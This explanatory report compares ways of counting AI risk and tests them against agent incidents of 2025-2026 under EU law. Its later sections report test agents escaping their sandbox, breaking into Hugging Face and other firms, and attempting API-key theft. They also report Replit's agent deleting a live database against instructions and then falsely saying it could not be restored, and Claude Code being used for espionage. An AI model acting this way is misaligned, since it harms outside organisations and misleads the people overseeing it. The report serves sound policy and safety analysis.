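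They also forecast the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour, using the formula above with a different pᵢ for each query. This chance can be high even if no single query is likely to succeed. For example, 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 50,000 chance would produce at least one success 86% of the time.

In a second set of experiments, Jones and colleagues tested whether models would choose to seek power, avoid being switched off or copy themselves elsewhere. They gave a model up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. But answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools.

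The method assumes that people will use the model much as the testers did. But attackers try another approach when one fails, and customers find new uses. The experiments also extrapolated by a factor of 1,000 at most, far less than the gap between most tests and actual use. Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method after release as well, when real queries can replace the invented ones. For agents, a tester could treat a whole 200-action task as one query, but running each task hundreds of times would be expensive.

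### Eight weeks of persuasion

Small effects don't always accumulate. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with 18,978 conversations that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. This doesn't establish that a chatbot could change someone's politics over eight weeks.

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, reports a field experiment with 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the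 policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

Part of the reason may be that people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, which gives it few chances to argue. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. People can also forget an argument or hear a better one the next day, whereas an order deleted from a database stays deleted until somebody restores it. The compounding formula counts a task as failed after one harmful action, whatever happens later.

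A one-point shift could still matter across a large population, even though it barely accumulated over time. If it held for a chatbot with ten million users, it would change about 100,000 answers.

### Many employers, one model

Suppose three employers each reject 30% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, 2.7% of people who apply to all three are rejected by all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If the employers use the same model with the same settings, they all reject the same 30%.

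| Out of 1,000 applicants | Independent decisions | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| No rejections | 343 | 700 |
| One rejection | 441 | 0 |
| Two rejections | 189 | 0 |
| Three rejections | 27 | 300 |
| Total rejections | 900 | 900 |

Each employer rejects 300 people in both cases, so neither an employer looking at its own records nor a regulator examining each decision separately would notice the difference. It appears only when someone counts how many rejections each applicant received.

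Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are unqualified and all three employers correctly reject them. Each employer also wrongly rejects 100 of the 800 qualified applicants. If the mistakes are independent, one or two qualified people end up with no offer, compared with 100 if the employers share a model. Even if the shared model made half as many mistakes, 50 qualified people would have no offer.

Goemans and colleagues call this kind of risk *monoculture*. When one or a few models become dominant, their subtle flaws spread everywhere. They cite two studies of the problem. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) analysed a mathematical model in which employers hire one after another from the same applicants. If two employers use the same ranking, the second gets the next name on the list, whereas with separate rankings the second employer's choice draws on new evidence and may correct a mistake made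 by the first employer. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that employers can end up with worse hires overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. Each employer may still prefer the shared algorithm, because each considers only its own hires.

Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested the effect on standard datasets. When decision-makers trained their models on the same data, the same people reliably tended to get bad results from all the models. Sharing a general-purpose model had mixed effects, depending on how each user adapted it. Three employers that write their own instructions for the same language model would therefore probably shut out between 2.7% and 30% of applicants.

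### One fault in a fleet

Waymo's driverless cars have a good safety record per mile. They had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers in the company's own analysis of more than 270 million miles up to June 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). But on 11 November, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure. One had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo, which reported no collisions or injuries, then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

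If one human driver misreads a road closure, other drivers have little reason to stop driving. But Waymo's cars run similar software, so a mistake by one is evidence that the others could make it too. That makes it reasonable to take them all off freeways, even though nobody was hurt, while they continue to carry passengers on city streets.

A rate per mile can hide this kind of fault. Suppose one mile in a million includes an unusual closure and the cars mishandle every one. They would make 270 mistakes in 270 million miles, a failure rate of one in a million per mile but 100% per closure. The low injury rate would still be good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers overall, but it would be a poor guide to what happens at the next closure.

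One update can repair the whole fleet, but only if the company knows what to change. By 30 November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls and still had no fix for one, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

### Agents that interact

The three employers' models never communicate, but agents that exchange messages or share resources can cause harm even if each works well alone. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways this can happen inside one organisation.

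*Miscoordination* occurs when agents with compatible goals fail to work together. The furniture shop's sales agent might promise a customer delivery on Thursday while its warehouse agent books the van for Friday, even though both followed their instructions. Reid and colleagues trace such failures to lost or misread messages and to agents' wrong assumptions about what other agents know.

Conflict can arise even if the agents belong to the same company. If a sales agent's target is the number of orders and a delivery agent's target is low fuel costs, the sales agent may promise next-day delivery everywhere while the delivery agent holds vans until they are full. Both could meet their targets while customers wait. The company would learn little from testing either agent separately.

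*Collusion* harms people outside the group. Pricing agents at two rival shops might each learn that the other responds immediately to a price cut, and both might keep prices high without any instruction to do so. Customers would pay more, but neither shop would find a malfunction in its own agent. Reid and colleagues would not cover this case because they deal only with agents under one organisation's control.

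In a *cascade*, one agent's mistake becomes part of the next agent's input. If five agents work in sequence and each introduces an error 1% of the time, about 4.9% of results will contain at least one error. Suppose three more agents check the results and each misses 10% of errors. If they work independently, 1 error in 1,000 gets past all three, but if the second and third accept the first one's verdict, 100 in 1,000 do. Reid and colleagues call this tendency to accept another agent's verdict conformity bias, and they list the shared weaknesses of agents built on similar models as a separate problem.

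Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole group in stages, starting with simulations and gradually increasing its exposure to real consequences. They don't think any single method is reliable enough yet, so they look for agreement between several, such as simulations, records of real use and deliberate attacks by testers. These tests would probably catch the delivery mix-up at the furniture shop, but would be less likely to catch a cascade that starts only when thousands of customers order at once.

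### Parent agents and sub-agents

Some agents split a task into parts and start other agents, called sub-agents, to do them. If every running instance counts as an agent, a parent with five sub-agents is six agents. Suppose each takes 200 actions, and each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful failure. Each agent then has a 2% chance of at least one failure, but the whole task takes 1,200 actions and has an 11% chance. An estimate of the task's risk should therefore count the parent and its sub-agents as one agent.

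The 11% figure also holds only if the agents fail independently. If the parent misunderstands the request and passes the mistake on, all five sub-agents may fail together. It makes more sense to count agents separately for permissions, because a sub-agent that only reads documents doesn't need its parent's right to delete them. Agents that serve a combined purpose would still count as one system under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

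Sub-agents also distort time-based measures of autonomy. Anthropic measures how long Claude Code works before it stops, but notes that sub-agents can do more work at once, which shortens each turn. An agent that divides an hour's work among five sub-agents might finish in 15 minutes and appear less autonomous, even though it took more actions without supervision. Counting actions per task would avoid this, but Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from its customers' agents into sessions, so it can't always tell whether 1,200 tool calls belonged to one large task or six smaller ones.

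## Can risk be counted by path to harm?

A *path to harm* is the sequence of events that leads from an AI system or its user to a harm. It includes whatever has to happen after an agent fails before anyone suffers a loss, which the agent's failure rate leaves out. To count risk by path, an analyst first picks a harm, such as a company losing its files to hackers. She then works back to who would do it, what steps they would have to take, where AI would help them, which defences they would meet and how much the victim would lose. Finally, she estimates a number for each.

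Software flaws show why the later events matter. Researchers and companies record tens of thousands of them every year, and AI can help find more, but attackers exploit only a small share. A flaw is a hazard that does harm only if somebody attacks it before the victim installs a fix and the attack gets past any other defences.

The count still matters, because if the total doubles and attackers exploit the same share, the number of exploited flaws doubles too. But even that number doesn't measure harm, since one flaw might let criminals into a thousand companies and another into a single test server. Nor does it show how much of the harm involved AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that the common flaw-tracking sites typically don't record AI's part in an attack.

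### A ransomware attack in numbers

In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and demand money to unlock them. Suppose criminals launch 100 such attacks a year, and an AI model helps them write more convincing emails that trick staff into giving up their passwords.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 100 | 100 |
| Chance of getting in by email | 20% | 30% |
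| Chance of then reaching the main servers | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of then encrypting the files and backups | 40% | 40% |
| Chance that the whole attack succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $15 million |

The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each of the three steps. AI help raises it from 2% to 3%, which adds one success and $5 million in losses a year. The other $10 million would have been lost anyway.

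A defence anywhere on the path can offset the AI's contribution. If the companies kept backups offline and this halved the chance of the last step, attacks with AI would succeed 1.5% of the time, less often than attacks without AI did before the change. The model's score on a capability test would stay the same.

AI might also increase the number of attacks. If criminals could launch 150 attacks instead of 100, at the old success rate of 2%, three would succeed instead of two. If the success rate also rose to 3%, 4.5 would succeed. Each change alone adds one success, but together they add 2.5, so an analyst who assessed them separately would miss $2.5 million of added loss.

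None of these inputs is known exactly. Suppose the analyst is 90% confident, for each of the number of attacks, the gain in the success rate and the loss per success, that the true value is between half and double the best guess. The table shows the resulting range for the added yearly loss, assuming each uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Uncertain inputs | Range if the errors are independent | Range if the errors all go the same way |
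|---|---|---|
| One | $2.5 million to $10 million | $2.5 million to $10 million |
| Two | $1.9 million to $13 million | $1.3 million to $20 million |
| Three | $1.5 million to $17 million | $0.6 million to $40 million |

An analyst who overrates criminals will probably overestimate both how many attacks they launch and how much they gain from AI. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but these push the range towards the last column. A year of real data wouldn't settle the matter either, because even without AI, chance alone would produce three or more successes in about a third of years.

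### Methods from reactors and aircraft

Nuclear engineers have estimated risk this way since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which Jackson and colleagues describe as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees. A *fault tree* starts with the disaster, such as damage to the reactor's core, and works back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An *event tree* starts with one fault, such as a power cut, and branches forwards depending on whether each safety system works.

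Regulators can then limit the total risk. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. That limit equals one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues calculate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a paper from the research organisation SaferAI. For British nuclear plants, the regulator considers a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

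These methods work best when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Nobody has such a list for a general-purpose AI model, and attackers make the task harder because, unlike broken parts, they adapt to safeguards. For example, a criminal who runs into a good email filter will try something else.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also uses structured expert estimates, so relying on expert judgement is not unique to AI risk assessment. However, nuclear experts know much more about how pumps and valves behave than anyone knows about an AI-assisted attack that has never happened.

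### What the cyberattack models find

SaferAI has applied its method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers by the number of attacks each launches in a year, the probability that an attack succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. They divide an attack into as many as 14 steps, using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics.

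The researchers first estimated the losses without AI, mostly from records that predate its wide use by criminals. They then estimated how each number would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve hacking tasks of a given difficulty. For ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts each made 50 estimates, with a range for each, then discussed and revised them. This was too slow to repeat for the other eight kinds of attack, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different security experts instead.

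A computer combined the estimates by repeatedly drawing random values from the experts' ranges. Each draw used values from only one expert, so that an expert who was pessimistic about every step produced a pessimistic total.

In seven of the nine cases, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss, most of all for amateur phishing. In some cases AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly made attacks more successful or more damaging. The estimated losses were higher still for a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the study's two benchmarks. Today's best models are probably closer to that hypothetical AI than to the models of 2025, given how well OpenAI's Astra did on hacking tests in August 2026.

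The expected loss appeared to fall for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts' explanation, that AI tools of the time might hinder a skilled attacker, is plausible. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original estimates, which left less room for rare, very large losses and so lowered the average. The apparent fall is therefore weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful.

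In the small-company ransomware model, which allows a direct comparison, human and simulated experts' estimates of probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the human experts' figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' figure. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help people decide which risks to look at first.

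A more recent risk model also accounts for how a developer releases its AI. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) multiply the added harm by 1 if anyone can pay to use the AI online, by less than 1 if only approved customers can, and potentially by more than 1 if anyone can download it, because users can then remove its safeguards. They chose these multipliers and most of their other inputs themselves, for illustration.

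Anterola and colleagues take their figure for existing harm from outside research, which put the global cost of cybercrime at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion. If AI added 1% to the harm, that would be $5 billion a year by the global estimate but $166 million by the FBI figure. Anterola and colleagues prefer the global estimate because many victims never report their losses, but it also includes what companies spend on defence.

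### Risk thresholds and who uses them

A *risk threshold* is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be, while a *capability threshold* concerns only what a model can do. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. They thought risk estimates were still too unreliable to be the only basis for deciding whether to release a model.

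In the ransomware example, suppose the limit is $2 million of added loss a year. With 100 attacks and a loss of $5 million per success, the success rate can rise by 0.4 percentage points, to 2.4%. If AI only helps with the emails, the chance of getting in can rise from 20% to 24%. The developer would then ask experts what test score would imply a chance above 24%, and make that score its capability threshold.

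A common unit such as dollars or deaths lets a company compare hacking with biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it prevents the most harm. If the company sets its limit in advance, it also can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it can still choose an estimate that suits it. With three uncertain inputs, the added loss in the example could plausibly be from $1.5 million to $17 million, so a company with a $2 million limit could defend a figure on either side of it. Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors and asking different people to estimate different steps, so that no single assessor produces the total.

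How much risk a limit allows also depends on which paths it covers. US regulators used to limit the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast in a rocket launch to 30 in a million each. They replaced these with one limit of 100 in a million for all three together, close to the old total. If an AI regulator allowed $2 million of added loss per path, a developer could count phishing by email and phishing by phone as separate paths and double its allowance.

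Someone also has to decide what probability of harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of other industries and countries in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion.

No leading AI company seems to have set a risk threshold that combines probability and severity yet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined the safety policies of twelve companies and found that none expressed acceptable risk this way. Some companies gave only the severity. For example, xAI used more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google's September 2025 cyber threshold came close by referring to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gave no number. The current policies of Anthropic,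 OpenAI and Google still define their thresholds mainly by what AI can do or how people use it.

AI laws have the same gap. California and New York define a catastrophe by its size but set no maximum probability. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers of the most advanced ones to estimate and model systemic risk with "state of the art" methods. Jackson and colleagues observe that the code does not define these methods.

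California's definition is also limited to single incidents. If AI caused 200 extra successful ransomware attacks a year at $5 million each, the total damage would reach the law's $1 billion threshold, but no single attack would.

### Paths that nobody listed

A total covers only the paths that someone thought to include. Suppose the ransomware gang can also get in through a software flaw, which works 10% of the time whether or not the email works. The chance that at least one method works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37% instead of 30%. The expected loss with AI rises from $15 million to $18.5 million, so an analyst who considered only emails would underestimate the loss by $3.5 million.

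SaferAI's researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and they acknowledged that this could leave out new combinations, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading program. They thought such attacks were probably a small part of the risk over the following 12 months. That was a reasonable assumption for a one-year forecast in 2025, but it gets weaker as agents become more capable.

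The 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper raised the same problem and suggested that many current risk models in effect give a lower bound on risk. If the risk from the listed paths alone exceeds a company's limit, the company doesn't need to find the others before adding safeguards, but a low total can't show that an AI model is safe.

SaferAI's models can also overestimate risk, because they assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders don't respond with new defences. In practice, safeguards may keep some criminals out, and companies may improve their backups.

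### Precise numbers from uncertain guesses

Some workshop participants doubted that more detailed risk models would be more accurate, since extra detail requires extra guesses. The quantities being guessed are also related. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too, but most risk models treat such abilities as independent. Going from five inputs to ten raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45.

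In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) propose *Bayesian networks*, diagrams of causes and effects in which each event's probability depends on the events that lead to it. These networks can represent related steps and be updated with new evidence, but they need many probabilities. An event with ten yes-or-no causes has 1,024 combinations of them, and in the most general version the analyst needs a probability for each.

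Checking the results is harder still. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that risk models describe haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Researchers can test some steps, for instance with uplift trials on novice hackers, but a good match on one step wouldn't validate the whole path.

The best reply is that a vague judgement is no more accurate than a number and is harder to correct. If one expert thinks AI raises an attacker's chance of getting in to 30% and another thinks 22%, they know what to investigate, whereas they may not notice that they disagree if both write that AI provides "significant uplift". Later events can also clearly show that a numerical forecast, such as a tenfold increase in damage due to AI, was wrong.

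Some conclusions don't depend on the uncertain numbers. In the ransomware example, offline backups halve the expected loss whether there are 50 attacks a year or 200, and whether each success costs $2 million or $10 million. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several models with different assumptions. The total loss might differ between models while the same defence prevents the most harm in all of them. This is a good argument for using the models to choose defences, but it helps much less with a risk threshold, which depends on the total loss.

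Averages can also obscure rare disasters. If one in 1,000 successful ransomware attacks cost $5 billion instead of $5 million, the average loss per success would double to about $10 million. At three successes a year, a $5 billion loss would occur about once in 330 years, so decades of records might not include one. Murray and colleagues accept that their method probably underestimates such risks and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. A company could then report the chance of losing more than $1 billion alongside the average loss.

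### Harms without a clear path

Murray and colleagues don't claim that their method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption to the labour market. These harms may have no attacker, no moment of success and no single model that caused them. If employers hire fewer junior staff because of AI, they may have fewer experienced people later and rely on AI even more. Bayesian networks can't represent this kind of feedback loop without extensions.

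Koessler and colleagues suggest that a risk threshold could cover only direct harms, which would exclude job losses caused by AI. That makes sense when a company has to decide whether to release one model, since it can hardly forecast that model's effect on employment. But if the company's threshold is the only limit on AI risk, nobody will be responsible for the harms it excludes.

It is often better to measure a slow harm directly than to multiply guesses about each step on the path to it. Kalla's experiment on covert persuasion measured people's political attitudes directly, so he didn't have to estimate how often the subject would come up, how many arguments each person would read or how quickly people would forget them. But researchers can measure such a harm only once it has begun.

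## How does each unit fit the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026?

Between July 2025 and September 2026, companies and outside researchers disclosed incidents in which AI agents damaged or broke into real systems. Some of the agents were still being trained or tested. One was a commercial product that made a mistake, and spies used another. Lawmakers and developers had chosen most of their units of analysis before these incidents, so the incidents are a fair check on those choices.

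### Agents that got out of their tests

On 11 May 2026, AI agents uploaded hundreds of malicious packages to RubyGems, a public registry for sharing Ruby code. The registry stopped accepting new accounts for four days and removed more than 500 files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). Four months later, three outside researchers attributed the attack to OpenAI's internal agents (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026, *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*).

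The agents seem to have been doing ordinary web research. One left a comment about documents from Southwark, a London borough (Willison, 2026). But Kitts and colleagues also found attempts to steal users' API keys, which let software act on a person's account. They couldn't tell whether any attempt had worked. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems but described their tasks as harmless, and it could not confirm the attempted thefts.

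The July incident is much better documented. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. These included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and the agents rarely gave up on those. The agents set up an unauthorised message board and searched other companies' computers for answers. Redwood Research, a safety organisation that investigated the case with METR, counted about 1,200 agents on the board and more than 70,000 messages and files.

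The main victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained passwords and some private data. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had changed any software it shipped. They also got into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into OpenAI's own research network. An unreleased research model did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI has since released, copied some private test data into a public dataset.

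According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, and the company linked the alert to the intrusion the next day. One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board and getting internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant the earlier finding was.

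Google and Anthropic have had similar cases. Google disclosed on 18 September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations over the summer, according to Constantin (2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

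Outside organizations sometimes run the tests instead of the developer. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions on the open internet during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute had not explicitly told the agents how they could use the internet, which it identified as a possible cause.

### An accident and a spying campaign

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a business application with an agent from Replit, which sells AI coding tools. The agent deleted his live database after he had told it to make no more changes. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then wrongly reported that nobody could restore the data, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's chief executive apologised and promised that the company would automatically keep test databases separate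 from live ones.

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions in each attack. Anthropic had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts and warning the targets.

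### Eight units and three kinds of case

The table applies the rules and practices of late 2026 to all these cases, and treats the EU's postponed high-risk rules as if they were in force. Each cell shows, in order, whether the unit would have brought the case under a rule or review beforehand, whether it could have revealed the case while it was happening, and whether it identifies somebody who is accountable for it.

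| Unit | Agents in training or testing | Replit's accident | Spying with Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system, sorted by use | No / no / no | No / no / no | No / no / no |
| Model, sorted by training compute | Disputed / no / disputed | Probably / no / wrong company | Yes / no / partly |
| Company | Yes / no / yes | No / no / no | Yes / no / partly |
| Capability | Yes / no / no | No / no / no | Partly / no / no |
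| Consequential decision | No / no / no | No / no / no | No / no / no |
| Deployment | Partly / no / yes | Yes / no / shared | No / no / no |
| Action | Yes / yes / no | Yes / yes / partly | Partly / yes / partly |
| Path to harm | No / no / partly | Yes / no / partly | Yes / no / partly |

The first row may be the most surprising, because the EU AI Act sorts systems by use, yet its list of high-risk uses does not include hacking companies. The list covers what a provider intends, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face. Coding tools are not on the list either. The entry for critical infrastructure covers AI that helps keep a power grid safe, for example, but not an agent that breaks into one. Laws on consequential decisions cover none of these cases because no agent was deciding anything about a person's job, loan or home.

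The Hugging Face incident happened during a capability test, where the same model can be far more dangerous to outsiders than it is in a product. OpenAI was running ExploitGym to decide which safeguards its models needed, and it ran the models with fewer safeguards than its products have. Afterwards, it measured how often a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than 100-fold with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions.

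Deleting Lemkin's database, by contrast, required no unusual ability, so no capability threshold would have applied. The answer for the spying campaign is "partly" because companies set different thresholds. OpenAI and Google have thresholds for cyberattacks, but Anthropic, whose model the spies used, has no separate one.

Actions were the easiest unit to detect but among the hardest to trace to anyone. Hugging Face recovered a log of about 17,600 agent actions from five days in July, according to Dubach, but still could not identify the intruder. OpenAI could have identified its own agents sooner, but it was not running its chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Anthropic had to investigate to link the spies' actions to accounts and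 infer who was behind them, and a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to be held accountable.

A rule requiring approval for every deletion from a live database would have stopped the Replit agent. A log of the agent's actions would not show who should have set that rule. Replit had designed a product in which the agent could reach live data, and Lemkin had relied on a written instruction to restrain it. The table therefore describes responsibility for the deployment as shared.

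In the Replit case, the compute threshold regulates the wrong company. Replit's agent ran on models that other companies had trained, and if those models were above the threshold, their developers had the legal duties. Those developers might have trained a model to follow instructions more reliably, but they could not separate Replit's databases. A company test like California's would not have covered Replit either, because Replit was not training frontier models.

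A company test works better for agents still in a laboratory. California's law covers a developer from the start of training and extends to large developers' internal use of their models, so it applies even if nobody has bought the model. A deployment register covers internal tests only if somebody decides that they are deployments. Responsibility would then be clear, because OpenAI ran the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in and the UK institute ran its own. A register would also miss deployments by spies, who would not register them.

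The published models of paths to harm had a similar gap. SaferAI's nine cyberattack models from 2025 all begin with a human attacker, so none would have included a path that starts with an exam question. They did include state espionage, and estimated on weak evidence that AI reduced the expected loss from it. One campaign with a few successful break-ins does not refute that estimate. Omitting a path is worse than estimating its risk incorrectly, because an analyst can correct the estimate.

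### Does the AI Act reach a model still in testing?

The table marks the compute threshold as disputed because OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The Act's duties on providers of models with systemic risk are part of a product law, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model is placed on the market. A company *places a model on the market* when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of its business.

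Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He thinks lawmakers never imagined agents escaping from a test, and that it would be a stretch to say a company had put an escaped agent into service.

The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions. Hugging Face's servers were a real-world setting, but an escape is a poor fit for the Act's definition of such testing, which is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data.

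The European Commission told Soares that the duties on providers of advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", which in its view begins with the main pre-training run. The Act partly supports this view, because the duty to notify the Commission about a large model, sometimes before training starts, would make little sense if the law didn't apply to models until their release. The preamble also states that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. But a preamble can only help a court interpret an article, not override it, so the exclusion in Article 2(8) remains a serious obstacle to the Commission's view.

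In practice, the Commission seems to take a narrower position. Bot Mutiny reports that an unnamed official told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

This reading would let the Commission act after incidents like the one in July, but it makes a poor trigger. A developer can check in advance whether it has put a model on the market, but not whether a model will escape and affect somebody in Europe. If two developers ran the same badly isolated test, and one agent broke into a company with European customers while the other broke into a company with none, only the first developer would be in breach of EU law, even though both took the same risk. A regulator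 that wants safer tests would have to apply the duties to both before anything happened, and the official said the Commission would not do that.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Commission's powers apply to models still in testing. He also sees a parallel in the EU's product liability rules, under which a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asks whether an AI developer should only have to have wanted no harm, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent harm. The second standard seems better suited to agents, because almost no developer will want its agents to escape.

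OpenAI's unreleased model might also be covered because the Commission treats everything a developer builds from one large pre-training run as the same model. If the unreleased model came from the same run as a product already on sale in the EU, it would arguably be on the market already. OpenAI describes it only as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which does not establish whether it came from such a run. Sol's own part in the incident may be easier to cover. In its first public notice, on 21 July, OpenAI distinguished Sol from "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggests that Sol had already been released.

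### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models and require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), it can also evaluate a model before release. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers began, as Stan reported in July.

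OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily given the Office documents about their incidents. Euronews reported on 14 October that the Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. In a speech that day, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Neither company had been found in breach by then.

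The Office's strongest power fits these cases poorly, because the Office can't recall a model that nobody has bought. OpenAI itself locked away the model's parameters. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider facing restrictions could also say that it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to specify what they could require, perhaps including limits on internet access until a developer has solved its safety problems. Such limits would be much more useful against an escape than a sales ban. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office already has the legal powers but needs political support, money and technical expertise.

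Timing is another difficulty, because the agents attacked RubyGems in May and Hugging Face in July, and the Commission could not fine anyone until August. OpenAI might well argue that the power to fine does not cover earlier conduct. A failure to report an incident would be easier to fine, since it can continue after the power begins.

On 18 September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face break-in. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading its duty to report narrowly, and adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident has to be before it must be reported.

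### What counts as an incident

The Act's definition of a *serious incident*, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

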